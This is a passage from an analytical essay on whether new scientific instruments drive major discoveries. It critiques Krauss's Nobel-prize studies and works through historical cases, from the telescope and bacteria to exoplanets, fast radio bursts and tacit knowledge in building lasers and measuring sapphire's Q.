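Krauss's definition makes that result almost certain, because it covers any shareable technique that extends the senses or the mind, including mathematics and statistics. Statistical methods alone appear in 62% of the discoveries. The Nash equilibrium, an idea from game theory, and Roger Penrose's proof about black holes both count because they relied on mathematics, although neither required an instrument in the sense used here, which is a device or a laboratory procedure. His figures for particular instruments are more informative.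 Centrifuges, X-ray diffraction and spectrometers, which separate light or other signals into their components, each contributed to at least 10% of the discoveries.

Krauss defends the broad definition by pointing out that people also observe, guess and experiment in business and everyday life, but rarely use particle accelerators outside science. That is a reasonable argument about how to describe science, but scientists also use sophisticated methods in work that leads nowhere. If 98 out of 100 routine physics papers use mathematics or an instrument, the fact that 100 out of 100 prize-winning papers do is little evidence that these methods lead to major discoveries.

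*Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a discovery as relying on a new tool if the tool was recently developed and the researchers were the first to apply it to their problem. *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (Krauss, 2026) reports that every discovery paper relied on a new method or tool. Krauss must be using "new" loosely here, because he also reports that in the 1800s the average tool was 30 years old when it led to a discovery.

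*Predictable serendipity* (2026), another of his papers, makes a similar argument about luck. It finds that about one in six of the discoveries involved a reported serendipitous moment. It argues that most of these surprises came soon after a new tool made them possible, and that other researchers with the same tool could have had them too. One of its examples, the discharge tube that led to X-rays, counts against this argument, since X-rays went unnoticed for years in laboratories that had such tubes.

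### The ten most used tools

Of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries, 149 (28%) were themselves methods or tools. Krauss also identified the ten tools that led to the most later prizes, each leading to at least four. The table gives his figures, with costs in 2025 dollars.

| Tool | Year | Inventors counted | Cost of the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray diffraction | 1912 | 1 | Under $1,000 |
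| Ultracentrifuge | 1924 | 1 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Modern statistics | 1925 | 1 | Under $1,000 |
| Particle accelerator | 1929 | 1 | About $470 |
| Electrophoresis | 1930 | 1 | Under $1,000 |
| Electron microscope | 1933 | 1 | About $2,800 |
| Partition chromatography | 1941 | 2 | Under $1,000 |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer | 1946 | 2 | About $7,400 |
| Maser, forerunner of the laser | 1954 | 1 | About $5,900 |
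| PCR | 1985 | 1 | Under $1,000 |

Electrophoresis and chromatography separate the substances in a mixture, and NMR identifies molecules by how their atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field.

The first versions were cheap, but later ones often were not. Ernest Lawrence built his first working accelerator for $25, or about $470 in today's money, and soon spent a hundred times as much on larger ones. The Large Hadron Collider, a distant descendant, cost billions. Once Theodor Svedberg had a centrifuge, he obtained the equivalent of about $124,000 to extend his research. A prototype's low price is therefore a poor guide to the cost of developing an instrument until it produces discoveries.

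The table also understates the work involved, and its count of people is better read as the number who became famous for each tool. The table credits PCR to Kary Mullis without the rest of the Cetus team, and the cost leaves out their salaries. It credits X-ray diffraction to Max von Laue without his two collaborators. It lists only Ernst Ruska for the electron microscope, though Krauss also names Max Knoll as a pioneer in the text.

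Krauss found that the inventors of the ten tools were 34 years old on average, compared with 39 for other Nobel discoverers. Eight of the ten tools came from people with degrees in more than one field, compared with 54% of the other discoveries. These differences may be real, but ten is a small sample. If toolmakers were no more likely than other discoverers to have such degrees, a result of eight or more out of ten would still occur about one time in eleven.

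His account of the inventors' aims is more useful. Most had run into the limits of an existing tool. Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because he could not learn enough about tiny particles with the microscope he was using. His student Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis because the ultracentrifuge was poor at separating proteins. Charles Townes is an exception, since he built the maser without a particular use in mind.

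### New fields and methods papers

In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, Krauss (2025) extends the argument from discoveries to whole fields, tracing the origins of more than 350 and concluding that they consistently begin with a new method or tool. Statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible. However, about a quarter of the fields are the study of a tool or method, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography. These support the claim by definition, since laser physics, for example, could not have come before the laser. The remaining three-quarters are better evidence, though some of those fields began with a mathematical or statistical technique rather than an instrument.

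In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, a study of ordinary papers, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) trained software to recognise papers whose main contribution is a new method, and applied it to more than 3 million articles from two large databases. The share of such papers rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. The share rose fastest early in this period. Among the most cited 1% of papers, it grew by 3.42 percentage points a year between 1988 and 1991, up from 0.11 points a year before that. The researchers attribute the change mainly to cheap computers, statistical software, digital instruments and the growth of research using very large datasets.

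The classifier was right more than 93% of the time. If it made mistakes 7% of the time in each direction, a true share of 20% would appear as about 24% and a true share of 40% as about 41%, so random mistakes would make the rise look smaller than it was. A change in how scientists describe their work would be harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise, because the classifier relies on their wording. *The Rise of Methods-Driven Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) seems to be a journal version of the study. The journal accepted it the day after submission, following editorial review, so outside referees probably did not examine it.

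Even if the trend is real, it shows what scientists publish, not what leads to discoveries. Many of the new methods are algorithms and software, which need no new apparatus. Methods papers also make up 30% to 50% of papers at every level of citation, from the most cited 1% to the least cited. If important work depended mainly on new methods, we might expect methods papers to be much rarer among the least cited.

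### How long discoveries take to follow

The lag between a tool and a discovery is a more direct test of whether the tool was the last thing missing. Krauss finds that the average lag was 30 years in the 1800s, 21 in the first half of the twentieth century, 10 in the second half and 6 most recently. Taken at face value, these figures mean that scientists once took decades to make a discovery with a new instrument and now do so within several years.

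Part of the fall in the lag may come from how he measures it. A modern discovery uses many tools, and he counts the lag from one that was new. Suppose a discovery uses *k* tools, with ages spread evenly at random between 0 and 100 years. The newest is then on average 100 / (*k* + 1) years old, which is about 33 years for two tools and about 6 for fifteen. The average lag could shrink this much because scientists use more tools at once, even if no one exploits a new tool any faster.

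The lag also depends on which version of a tool we count from. Krauss gives the discovery of bacteria in 1674 as an example of a discovery that was almost inevitable once the tool existed. Microscopes were already about half a century old by then, but Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw the bacteria with far stronger lenses that he had ground himself. Counted from those lenses, the lag was only a few years. This seems the better starting point, because ordinary microscopes of the time lacked the resolution to show bacteria. But if we always count from the version that succeeded, we will always find a short lag.

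The astronomer Martin Harwit studied this question for his own field in his 1981 history, *Cosmic Discovery*. According to Astronomy's *Discovering the path to discovery* (2005), he found that advances in technology mattered most. The most important equipment either opened a new part of the spectrum, such as radio waves or X-rays, or greatly improved sensitivity or resolution. Harwit says that astronomers discovered quasars, X-ray stars and the cosmic microwave background as soon as they had the tools, and that theorists had not generally anticipated the biggest discoveries.

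Astronomy suits the claim unusually well, because astronomers can't experiment on a star and depend on whatever radiation reaches their detectors. A discovery in astronomy is often something that anyone could see by pointing the right detector at the right place, whereas the biologists who found that bacteria exchange genes had to think of an experiment first.

Even in astronomy, discoveries sometimes came long after the tools that made them possible. Radio transmitters and receivers made radio astronomy feasible in the 1920s, but the field hardly developed until astronomers obtained surplus military radar after 1945. William Herschel discovered infrared radiation in 1800, when a thermometer placed beyond the red end of a spectrum of sunlight warmed up. The first infrared observation of another body in the sky, the Moon, came in 1856. *Astronomy* attributes the delay to the physics of Herschel's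 day, which could not explain his finding. His thermometers were probably also too insensitive, since the Moon sends us far less heat than the Sun.

Harwit also used the speed of discovery to estimate how much is left to find. He compared astronomers to someone collecting baseball cards. At first nearly every card is new, but later more and more are duplicates. If all cards are equally common and four of the last ten were duplicates, the collector probably has about 40% of the set. Harwit used this reasoning to conclude that astronomers had found between a third and a half of the major phenomena. The method leaves out any phenomena whose signals no current instrument can detect, because they don't affect the rate of duplicates. If such phenomena exist, the true total is higher.

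### Did the question come first?

Krauss and Harwit mostly date tools and discoveries. To know whether a discovery was held up by the lack of a tool, we also need to know when someone first asked the question it answered. The philosopher Samuel Schindler collected dates of this kind for physics in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025). He examined the Nobel Prizes in physics from 1972 to 2024, whose citations honour 71 achievements. Of these, 27 were instruments or techniques and 33 were discoveries of a new kind of thing or a new property, such as a particle. He dated the first observation and the first correct explanation of each of the 33.

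In 14 cases the theory came first. The median time between prediction and observation was 38 years, which Schindler attributes to the difficulty of building the experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, for example, almost 50 years before they had an accelerator that could produce it. In these cases scientists already had the question and the theory, and they would have understood the answer. These discoveries are the best evidence in any of the counts that the lack of an instrument can delay progress for decades.

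The wait for predictions on this list may be longer than is typical in physics. Schindler suggests that the Nobel committee may favour predictions that were especially hard to confirm. The list would then omit predictions confirmed the following year with existing equipment.

The other 19 discoveries were surprises. The median time from observation to explanation was one year, and in six cases physicists explained the observation the same year. Some explanations took much longer, including that of superconductivity, which took 46 years. Schindler did not record when a suitable instrument first became available, so we can't tell from his dates whether physicists made the surprising observations promptly or could have made them much earlier.

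The division between surprises and predictions depends on some borderline cases. In 1967 James Bjorken predicted a pattern in how electrons scatter off the parts of a proton. Experimenters found it in 1968 without using his theory, then asked him to help interpret it. Schindler counts this as a surprise, along with the cosmic microwave background and the first exoplanet found around a Sun-like star, although the relevant theory was available for both of those. Counting all three as predicted would give 17 predicted discoveries and 16 surprises.

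His data also give reason to doubt that the lag is shrinking. The median time from observation to prize was 7 years for predicted discoveries and 20 for surprises. The wait for a Nobel Prize has also been growing, according to Krauss's companion study, *Science’s greatest discoverers*. A list of prizes up to 2022 therefore includes only the recent discoveries that the committee recognised fairly quickly, and many of these will be predicted ones. Physicists often build an instrument specifically to test a prediction, so the discovery comes almost immediately after the instrument.

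Physicists first detected gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, in 2015, the same year that an improved version of the LIGO detector began its search. The lag was close to zero because they had built LIGO for that purpose. The discovery still required a new instrument, but building more tools may not bring more discoveries at the same rate, because most tools would not be built to answer such a well-understood question.

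### The missing failures

All these studies start with successes and look backwards, so they don't measure how often a new instrument leads to a major discovery. A research funder deciding whether to pay for the next instrument needs that rate. Suppose engineers invent 200 instruments, of which 20 lead to one major discovery each and 180 lead to none. A study that starts with the discoveries will find a new instrument behind every one, even though only 10% of the instruments led to a discovery.

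Krauss acknowledges part of the difficulty when he writes that many new methods may be too limited to survive, and that we see only those that reach publication. Yet he also says that new discoveries become much more likely when a major new tool appears, and that this can help predict where they will come from. But in his data, a tool counts as major because it won a Nobel Prize or led to others, usually many years later. A real test would follow every new instrument described in, say, 1990 for thirty years.

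In the book Krauss also answers the objection that some great discoveries came from pure thought. He argues that tools made theories possible too, and gives quantum theory as an example. Physicists did develop quantum theory to explain measurements, but if every theory that explains a measurement counts as a result of the instrument, almost any science would fit the claim.

Reviewers have praised the book. According to Krauss's page about it, Nature's reviewer called it "paradigm challenging" and "deeply researched". Lutz Bornmann reviewed it for Scientometrics, but he co-authored the study of methods papers, so his review is not independent. It would be more useful for other researchers to recode the 761 discoveries from scratch. Schindler did something similar on a small scale when he had a second person classify the Nobel Foundation's descriptions of the discoveries as expected or surprising,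 and their classifications agreed closely.

### A cheap sensor that nobody in research had asked for

Ideally, we would measure an instrument's own effect by giving it to researchers at a time unrelated to their plans. Microsoft came close to doing this by accident in November 2010, when it released the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox games console, for about $150. Within days, hobbyists had worked out how to connect it to an ordinary computer. Researchers in robotics and computer vision could then record how people and objects moved in three dimensions without expensive equipment or much specialist skill.

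In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (2020), Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis compared what computer scientists and electrical engineers published before and after the Kinect arrived. Researchers produced more work afterward, and it covered a wider range of topics, further from what they had done before. The effects were stronger among people who had not previously worked on motion sensing.

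Microsoft designed the sensor for games, so researchers' interest in a particular problem can't explain when it appeared. The larger effect on newcomers suggests that many of them already had uses for motion data, and that cost or lack of expertise had kept them out. But Furman and Teodoridis measured publications, not major discoveries, and the Kinect made an existing kind of measurement cheaper. Their study is good evidence about instruments that let more people make a known measurement, but much weaker evidence about instruments that detect something for the first time.

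## Which discoveries did not come although the instrument existed?

Italians were wearing spectacles by about 1300, but nobody demonstrated a working telescope until 1608. Antoni van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s, two centuries before anyone showed that bacteria cause disease. If discoveries come soon after the instruments they depend on, these long delays need explaining.

Some discoveries were missed because the instrument was worse than it looks in hindsight, or was of little use without another technique. Others were missed because nobody asked the right question or examined a record that already contained the answer.

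### From spectacles to the telescope

Rolf Willach, who has spent years measuring old lenses, argues in the volume by van Helden and colleagues that the earliest spectacle lenses could never have made a telescope. He examined twelve from northern Germany, mostly from the fourteenth century, and concluded that glassworkers had blown a hollow glass ball, cut discs from it and ground only the inner side flat. A blown ball sags slightly under its own weight, so its surface curves more in one direction than another. This uneven curve did little harm in spectacles but would have ruined the image in a telescope.

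In the late fifteenth century, spectacle makers in Nuremberg began grinding the curved side of lenses in a mould, which could give a more regular surface. Willach tested 57 lenses made between the early 1500s and the mid-1600s. He paired each with a modern eyepiece and photographed an optician's chart through them from six metres away. Five lenses were good, four were mediocre and 48 were extremely bad. Even with a good lens, made before 1530, which enlarged the chart 3.3 times, the two smallest lines were as illegible as they were to the naked eye.

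Willach then covered all but the central 10 mm of that lens with a ring of card, and the whole chart became sharp. Opticians call such a ring an aperture stop, and the covers on Galileo's lenses were stops too. A stop also improved the image from other good lenses but did little for mediocre ones. Willach thinks Hans Lipperhey's invention in 1608 was to add a stop, which would explain how rivals could copy the telescope within weeks without learning to grind better lenses.

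Scholars who understood optics wanted wider lenses and mirrors, whereas a stop narrows the opening. Around 1580 the Englishman William Bourne proposed a lens about 30 cm wide, and several Italians hoped to use large mirrors, which need an even more accurate surface than lenses. A stop also blocks most of the light, so it was not an obvious improvement. According to *The invention of the telescope*, the Italian poet Raffaello Gualterotti had a tube with two lenses before 1608 but put it aside as "a feeble thing".

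The lens measurements are convincing, but the claim about Lipperhey is an inference from them and from the small stops in surviving telescopes. Cipher Mysteries' *review of the long route to the invention of the telescope* (2008) praises Willach's tests but calls his conclusions about the telescope's history "terribly, terribly weak". The reviewer, Nick Pelling, had argued for a rival Spanish inventor. If everyone copied the telescope by copying the stop, it is also odd that Clavius had to ask Galileo about it two years later. I think the stop probably mattered, whoever used it first.

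Even so, it accounts for only the last 80 years or so of a 300-year wait. Good lenses were also scarce during those 80 years. If Willach's sample is typical, someone who tried a stop on one random lens had about a one in eleven chance of success. With ten lenses the chance rises to about 60%, so a spectacle maker with plenty of lenses could have found one that worked in an afternoon if he had thought to try.

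### Seeing bacteria and blaming them

Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, refused to say how he made his best lenses, and he mounted them between brass plates that hide most of the glass. In *Neutron tomography of Van Leeuwenhoek's microscopes* (2021), Cocquyt, Zhou and colleagues looked inside two of his microscopes with neutrons, which show glass behind brass better than X-rays do. The weaker microscope has a ground lens. The stronger one magnifies 266 times and can separate details 1.35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) apart. Its lens is a ball of glass 1.3 mm wide with a tiny stem.

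The ball and stem match a method that the English scientist Robert Hooke published in 1678, after describing a version of it in 1665. The maker melts the end of a glass thread in a flame until it draws up into a ball. Hooke called such a lens "exceeding easie to make". Similar recipes were circulating, so we can't tell from the shape where Leeuwenhoek learned the method.

A simple calculation shows that the lens needed no special glass. A ball of diameter *D* and refractive index *n*, which measures how strongly the glass bends light, has a focal length of

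*f* = *nD* / (4(*n* − 1))

For ordinary glass with *n* = 1.52, *f* is 0.95 mm. Dividing the usual reading distance of 250 mm by *f* gives a magnification of 263, almost exactly the measured value.

Other people could therefore have made lenses like his. *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023* (Robertson, 2023) describes filming bacteria through replicas of Leeuwenhoek's microscopes. But a lens that shows bacteria in pond water may not be enough to study disease. A microscope's resolution is roughly λ / (2*NA*), where λ is the wavelength of light and the numerical aperture, *NA*, measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. Leeuwenhoek's strongest surviving lens has an *NA* of 0.37, which limits its resolution to 0.74 µm in green light even if the lens is perfect. The oil-immersion lenses of the late 1870s had an *NA* of about 1.25 and a limit of 0.22 µm.

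The better lenses mattered more for some diseases than for others. Anthrax bacteria are rods at least 1 µm thick and several µm long, and they crowd the blood of a dying animal. Physicians saw them around 1850 without staining them. The bacteria that cause tuberculosis are about 0.3 µm thick and almost transparent. Robert Koch found them in 1882 by staining them with synthetic dyes, which chemists had been making only since 1856. Leeuwenhoek sometimes stained tissue with saffron in cognac, but Robertson reports that modern saffron colours bacteria only weakly.

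Finding bacteria in a sick animal does not prove that they caused the illness, because the illness might have let them multiply. In 1876 Koch grew anthrax bacteria outside the body for several generations and then used them to give mice the disease. He later grew bacteria on slices of boiled potato and on gelatine, where a single cell multiplies into a separate colony. Picking one colony gives a *pure culture*, which contains only one kind of bacterium. Some seventeenth-century kitchens already had these materials, so the missing part was the method.

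Within a couple of years of Leeuwenhoek's publication, other people suggested that his little animals caused disease. The botanist Richard Bradley, who visited him, blamed epidemics on "poisonous insects" carried through the air. Leeuwenhoek rejected the idea in 1722. He offered to compare fluid from the blisters of smallpox, measles and scabies, but even a perfect comparison would not have revealed a bacterium that caused any of them, because smallpox and measles are caused by viruses and scabies by a mite.

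### Planets where nobody looked

Astronomers missed Saturn's largest moon, Titan, because nobody was looking for a moon. *The invention of the telescope* says that the best telescopes could have shown it for about a decade before Christiaan Huygens discovered it in 1655. Johannes Hevelius had already seen it but took it for a star. Huygens looked when Titan was moving back and forth along a straight line through Saturn, which made it easier to notice.

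The search for planets around other stars was harder. In 1952 the astronomer Otto Struve pointed out that a giant planet might orbit very close to its star. Its gravity would move the star back and forth, and a spectrograph could detect this as a small shift in the wavelengths of the star's light. In his paper, reprinted in Cosmic Reflections' *Otto Struve & Exoplanets, 1952*, he calculated that a planet of Jupiter's mass in a one-day orbit would change the star's velocity by 200 metres per second (m/s) in each direction, which the best spectrographs might just detect.

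Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced the first planet around a Sun-like star in 1995. It orbits 51 Pegasi every 4.2 days and has at least 0.47 times Jupiter's mass. We can estimate how fast it makes the star move by Struve's method. A planet that orbits a star like the Sun in *P* years travels at about 30 / *P*^(1/3) kilometres per second. For 4.2 days, *P* is 0.0116 and the planet's speed is 133 km/s. The star is about 2,230 times as heavy as the planet, so the star moves at 133 / 2,230 km/s, or about 60 m/s.

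| Date | Rough error of one measurement | Signal of 51 Pegasi b divided by error |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 200 m/s, judging by Struve's estimate | 0.3 |
| Late 1970s | 250 m/s for a fast survey instrument | 0.2 |
| 1980s | 15 m/s for the best | 4 |
| 1995 | 13 m/s | Nearly 5 |

Averaging many measurements helps here, as it does in cryo-EM. With *N* measurements that each have an error σ, the error in the size of the signal is about σ√(2/*N*). To measure a 60 m/s signal to within 12 m/s with the equipment of 1952, an astronomer would have needed about 560 measurements of the same star. Even that many would have been enough only if the errors were random, because slow drifts in the spectrograph would not have averaged out.

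The large gain in precision came around 1980, when Bruce Campbell and Gordon Walker in Canada passed starlight through a gas whose known absorption lines served as a reference for measuring wavelengths. The astronomer Joshua Winn, quoted in Cosmic Reflections, thinks that someone could probably have found 51 Pegasi's planet in the early 1960s, and surely in the 1980s. The numbers fit the 1980s much better.

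Krauss, in *Predictable serendipity*, is only partly right to credit the discovery to a "cutting-edge spectrograph". Mayor and Queloz's new spectrograph was hardly more precise than Walker's method had been for over a decade, but it was efficient, and they followed 142 stars while Walker's group followed about 21. Roughly one Sun-like star in a hundred has a giant planet in such a close orbit, so a sample of 21 stars has about a 19% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 142 has about a 76% chance. Winn says that Walker would have found the planet if the committee that allocated telescope time had let him observe more stars.

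Astronomers also expected other planetary systems to resemble ours. Jupiter takes twelve years to orbit the Sun and moves it by only about 13 m/s, so a search for planets like Jupiter needed extreme precision and years of observation. A planet with a four-day orbit produces a signal more than four times as large, which repeats every four days. A group that took Struve's idea seriously in 1980 could have measured many stars over a few nights each. According to Winn, Struve's paper influenced none of the pioneers. Its neglect could account for at most about 15 of the 43 years between the proposal and the discovery.

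Struve also noted that a planet passing in front of its star would dim the star by about 2%, which photometers could already measure. Astronomers first detected such a dimming in 1999. Only about one close orbit in ten is aligned so that we see the planet cross, and an observer would have had to monitor about 1,000 stars to expect one success. With a photometer that measured one star at a time, this was much less practical than one would expect from the 2% figure alone.

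### A burst in the archive

On 24 July 2001 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded an extremely bright flash lasting less than five thousandths of a second. Nobody noticed it for years. *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin* (Lorimer, 2007) reported that it came from far outside our galaxy. It was the first known fast radio burst, and astronomers have since found thousands.

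Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes (2024), in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts*, explain why the burst went unnoticed. The Parkes survey was looking for pulsars, dead stars that send out regular pulses. Since the 1970s, most pulsar searches had used software that finds repeating signals and misses a single flash. McLaughlin helped develop a program for finding single pulses, published in 2003. Lorimer and an undergraduate, Ash Narkevic, later ran this kind of search on the Parkes data, which took a few months on a desktop computer.

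The program had to undo an effect called *dispersion*. Thin gas in space delays low radio frequencies more than high ones, by a number of seconds equal to

4,150 × *DM* × (1/ν₁² − 1/ν₂²)

Here ν₁ and ν₂ are the lower and higher frequencies in megahertz, and *DM* measures how many electrons lie along the path. The burst's *DM* of 375 gives a delay of 0.35 seconds between 1,230 and 1,518 megahertz, the limits of the receiver. Adding the frequencies together without correcting for this delay would have smeared the flash over at least 70 times its true length. The program therefore tries many values of *DM* and looks for a sharp pulse. Even so, the software had wrongly discarded the brightest part of the signal as interference.

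Astronomers had been searching for single radio pulses from other galaxies since the early 1970s, with no confirmed success. The Parkes receiver watched 13 patches of sky at once, so its survey was equivalent to about 6,250 hours of observing one patch. *A new fast radio burst in the datasets containing the Lorimer burst* (2019) estimates that the survey should have caught about two bursts. At that rate, a similar receiver watching only one patch would have needed about 130 days of continuous observing for each burst, so the older equipment was less adequate than it seems.

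The difficulty after 2007 was doubt about whether the original burst came from space. Ninety hours of further observation showed no second burst from the same place. *Fast Radio Bursts* (2019) recounts that in 2011 archived data revealed artificial signals at Parkes that mimicked dispersion. *A search for dispersed radio bursts in archival Parkes Multibeam Pulsar Survey* (2012) says these signals raised suspicion that the original burst was terrestrial too. The doubts eased in 2013, when Dan Thornton and his colleagues reported four more bursts. Their new digital recorder had about eight times the frequency resolution, which let them check the dispersion precisely.

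Better analysis might also have helped here. The 2007 search stopped at a *DM* of 500, and in 2019 astronomers found a burst well beyond that limit in the same survey data. A second burst from another direction, with a different *DM*, would have made the first much easier to believe.

### How much time could thinking have saved?

The last column gives rough upper limits, and assumes that someone would have acted on the idea.

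| Discovery | Wait | What was missing | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | About 1300 to 1608 | Better lenses, then an aperture stop | 80 years |
| Bacteria as a cause of disease | 1670s to 1876 | Culture methods, and for some diseases stains and better lenses | Perhaps decades for anthrax, less for tuberculosis |
| Titan | About 1645 to 1655 | Anyone looking for a moon | 10 years |
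| 51 Pegasi b | 1952 to 1995 | Precision until about 1980, then a wide search for short orbits | 15 years |
| Fast radio bursts | 2001 to 2007 | A search of the data for single pulses | 6 years |

Inadequate hardware caused most of the delay for the telescope and for 51 Pegasi b, so these cases are weaker evidence against the importance of instruments than they seem from their dates alone. The fast radio burst is the clearest example of a discovery that faster analysis could have brought forward, because the data already existed and the search took only months on an ordinary computer. AI could plausibly shorten such delays by searching old records for unexpected signals.

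More hypotheses would have helped less than one might expect. PCR came twelve years after other biochemists had outlined it. Struve published the right idea about planets, and Bradley came close to the right one about disease, but neither idea led anyone to the discovery. Bradley's contemporaries had no good way to test his. Testing Struve's first required better spectrographs. Once astronomers had them, someone still had to choose his proposal over others and spend telescope time on it.

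## Why is a published design not enough to build a working instrument?

After one laboratory publishes the design of a working instrument, others often can't get their own version to work. For example, other groups took more than two years to match the atomic images from the first scanning tunnelling microscope. A common reason for such delays is *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people use but haven't written down, sometimes because they can't.

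### Knowing more than we can tell

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, is that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how.

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, perhaps because someone is keeping it secret or doesn't realise that the other person needs to be told. A cook might leave the temperature of her kitchen out of a bread recipe because her kitchen is always warm. *Somatic* knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi wrote down a rule for balancing, which is to correct a lean by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of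 the lean. Nobody can ride by calculating this, but a robot with fast enough reactions might.

*Collective* knowledge comes from living among other people. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding whether an imperfect loaf is acceptable depends on what the community expects of bread. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins argues that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but not collective knowledge, as far as anyone can foresee. He adds that all three feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with someone who already has the knowledge.

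### A laser that nobody could build from paper

Collins began with the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory that Collins calls Origin avoided this by sending very short electrical pulses across the tube instead of along it. Origin had a working laser in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

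Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the design of the TEA laser spread between laboratories. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed scientists at five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. He could easily tell which laboratories had succeeded, because a working laser could make the wall smoke.

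Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, sent someone to work there, or taken on someone who had worked there. Two attempts to learn from a person who knew all the details but had never built the laser failed.

Secrecy is part of the reason a published design is not enough. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done something, but never includes enough for anyone else to do it. British universities saw one another as competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing else.

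But the builders could not have written everything down even if they had wanted to, because they didn't know what mattered. One said he had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory handed out equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately, which one group found impossible. A second group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

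The length of one wire turned out to be more important. A circuit diagram doesn't show how long the wire between the capacitor and the top electrode should be. Because the capacitor was heavy, people working from the diagram put it on the bench and ran a long lead up to the electrode. A long lead has too much *inductance*, or opposition to a change in current, for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, Collins explains in *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (Physics Today, 2021).

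A simplified calculation shows the effect. In a circuit with inductance *L* and capacitance *C*, and little resistance, the current takes this long to reach its peak:

*t* = (π/2) × √(*LC*)

Suppose the capacitor is 0.02 microfarads and the lead has an inductance of 1 microhenry per metre. With a 20 cm lead, the current peaks after about 0.1 microseconds. An 80 cm lead doubles that time, which gives an arc longer to form.

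Collins later wrote that builders copied the short leads without knowing why they worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this is hard to call knowledge of any kind, because nobody seems to have known anything about the leads. That seems right, and it means a faithful copy can preserve a detail that neither the maker nor the copier has noticed. But one British group built what looked to them like an exact replica of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up.

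The early articles left out so much that Collins's study doesn't prove full written instructions would have failed. Collins also says the field suited his argument unusually well because it was too new for anyone to have learned the skill in training. A later article included scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. One American laboratory began by telephoning the people who wrote it to check the tolerances. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published before anyone knew whether the laboratory's laser would work.

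### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A wine glass rings when someone taps it and goes quiet when someone touches the rim. The *quality factor*, or *Q*, measures how slowly an object loses the energy of its vibration. If it vibrates *f* times a second, the size of the vibration falls to about 37% of its starting value in a time

τ = *Q* / (π*f*)

In the late 1970s Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University began reporting very high *Q* values for sapphire, up to 400 million at room temperature. At 40,000 vibrations a second, the vibration of such a crystal would take about 53 minutes to fade to 37% of its starting amplitude. These results interested Western physicists, who were looking for a mirror material for gravitational-wave detectors. The vibrations of a high-*Q* mirror are concentrated in a narrow band of frequencies, so they are less likely to hide a signal.

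Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million until the summer of 1999. Most mistakes make the measured Q too low, because the crystal hangs in a loop of thread and any friction there drains its energy. If the Western crystals were as good as the best Russian one, they were losing energy eight times as fast as they should have, and the apparatus caused seven-eighths of the loss.

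In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it but reached only about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them.

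They still trusted him because they had seen the apparatus improve when he adjusted it. He returned in June 1999 with another crystal. After about 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, they measured more than 100 million. American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, so the result did not depend on a special Russian crystal. The table shows what changed.

| Part of the method | Glasgow at first | Checkhov |
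|---|---|---|
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine silk for most runs |
| Length of thread | About as long as in a full-size detector | As short as possible |
| Pumping out the air | About 2.5 hours before each run | About half as long, except for final measurements |
| Grease on the thread | A laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from his own skin |
| When to accept a value | After several runs agreed | After days of small adjustments |

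The Russians had published some of this. Their 1985 book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal, and it included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But a reader could easily have taken the drawing for a simplified sketch, and couldn't have told from the word "film" how much fat to use. The amount matters because the thread sticks and slips if there is too little fat, and the crystal wobbles if there is too much.

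Checkhov had two ways of getting the amount of grease right. He could hang the crystal in a thick thread greased with lard, which left a faint ring on the crystal, and then replace the thick thread with a fine one that sat in the ring. Or he could run the fine thread across his nose or behind his ear to pick up grease from his skin. The Glasgow physicists tried the second method and found that only some of them had suitable skin. They recorded in their notebooks whose grease was on each thread.

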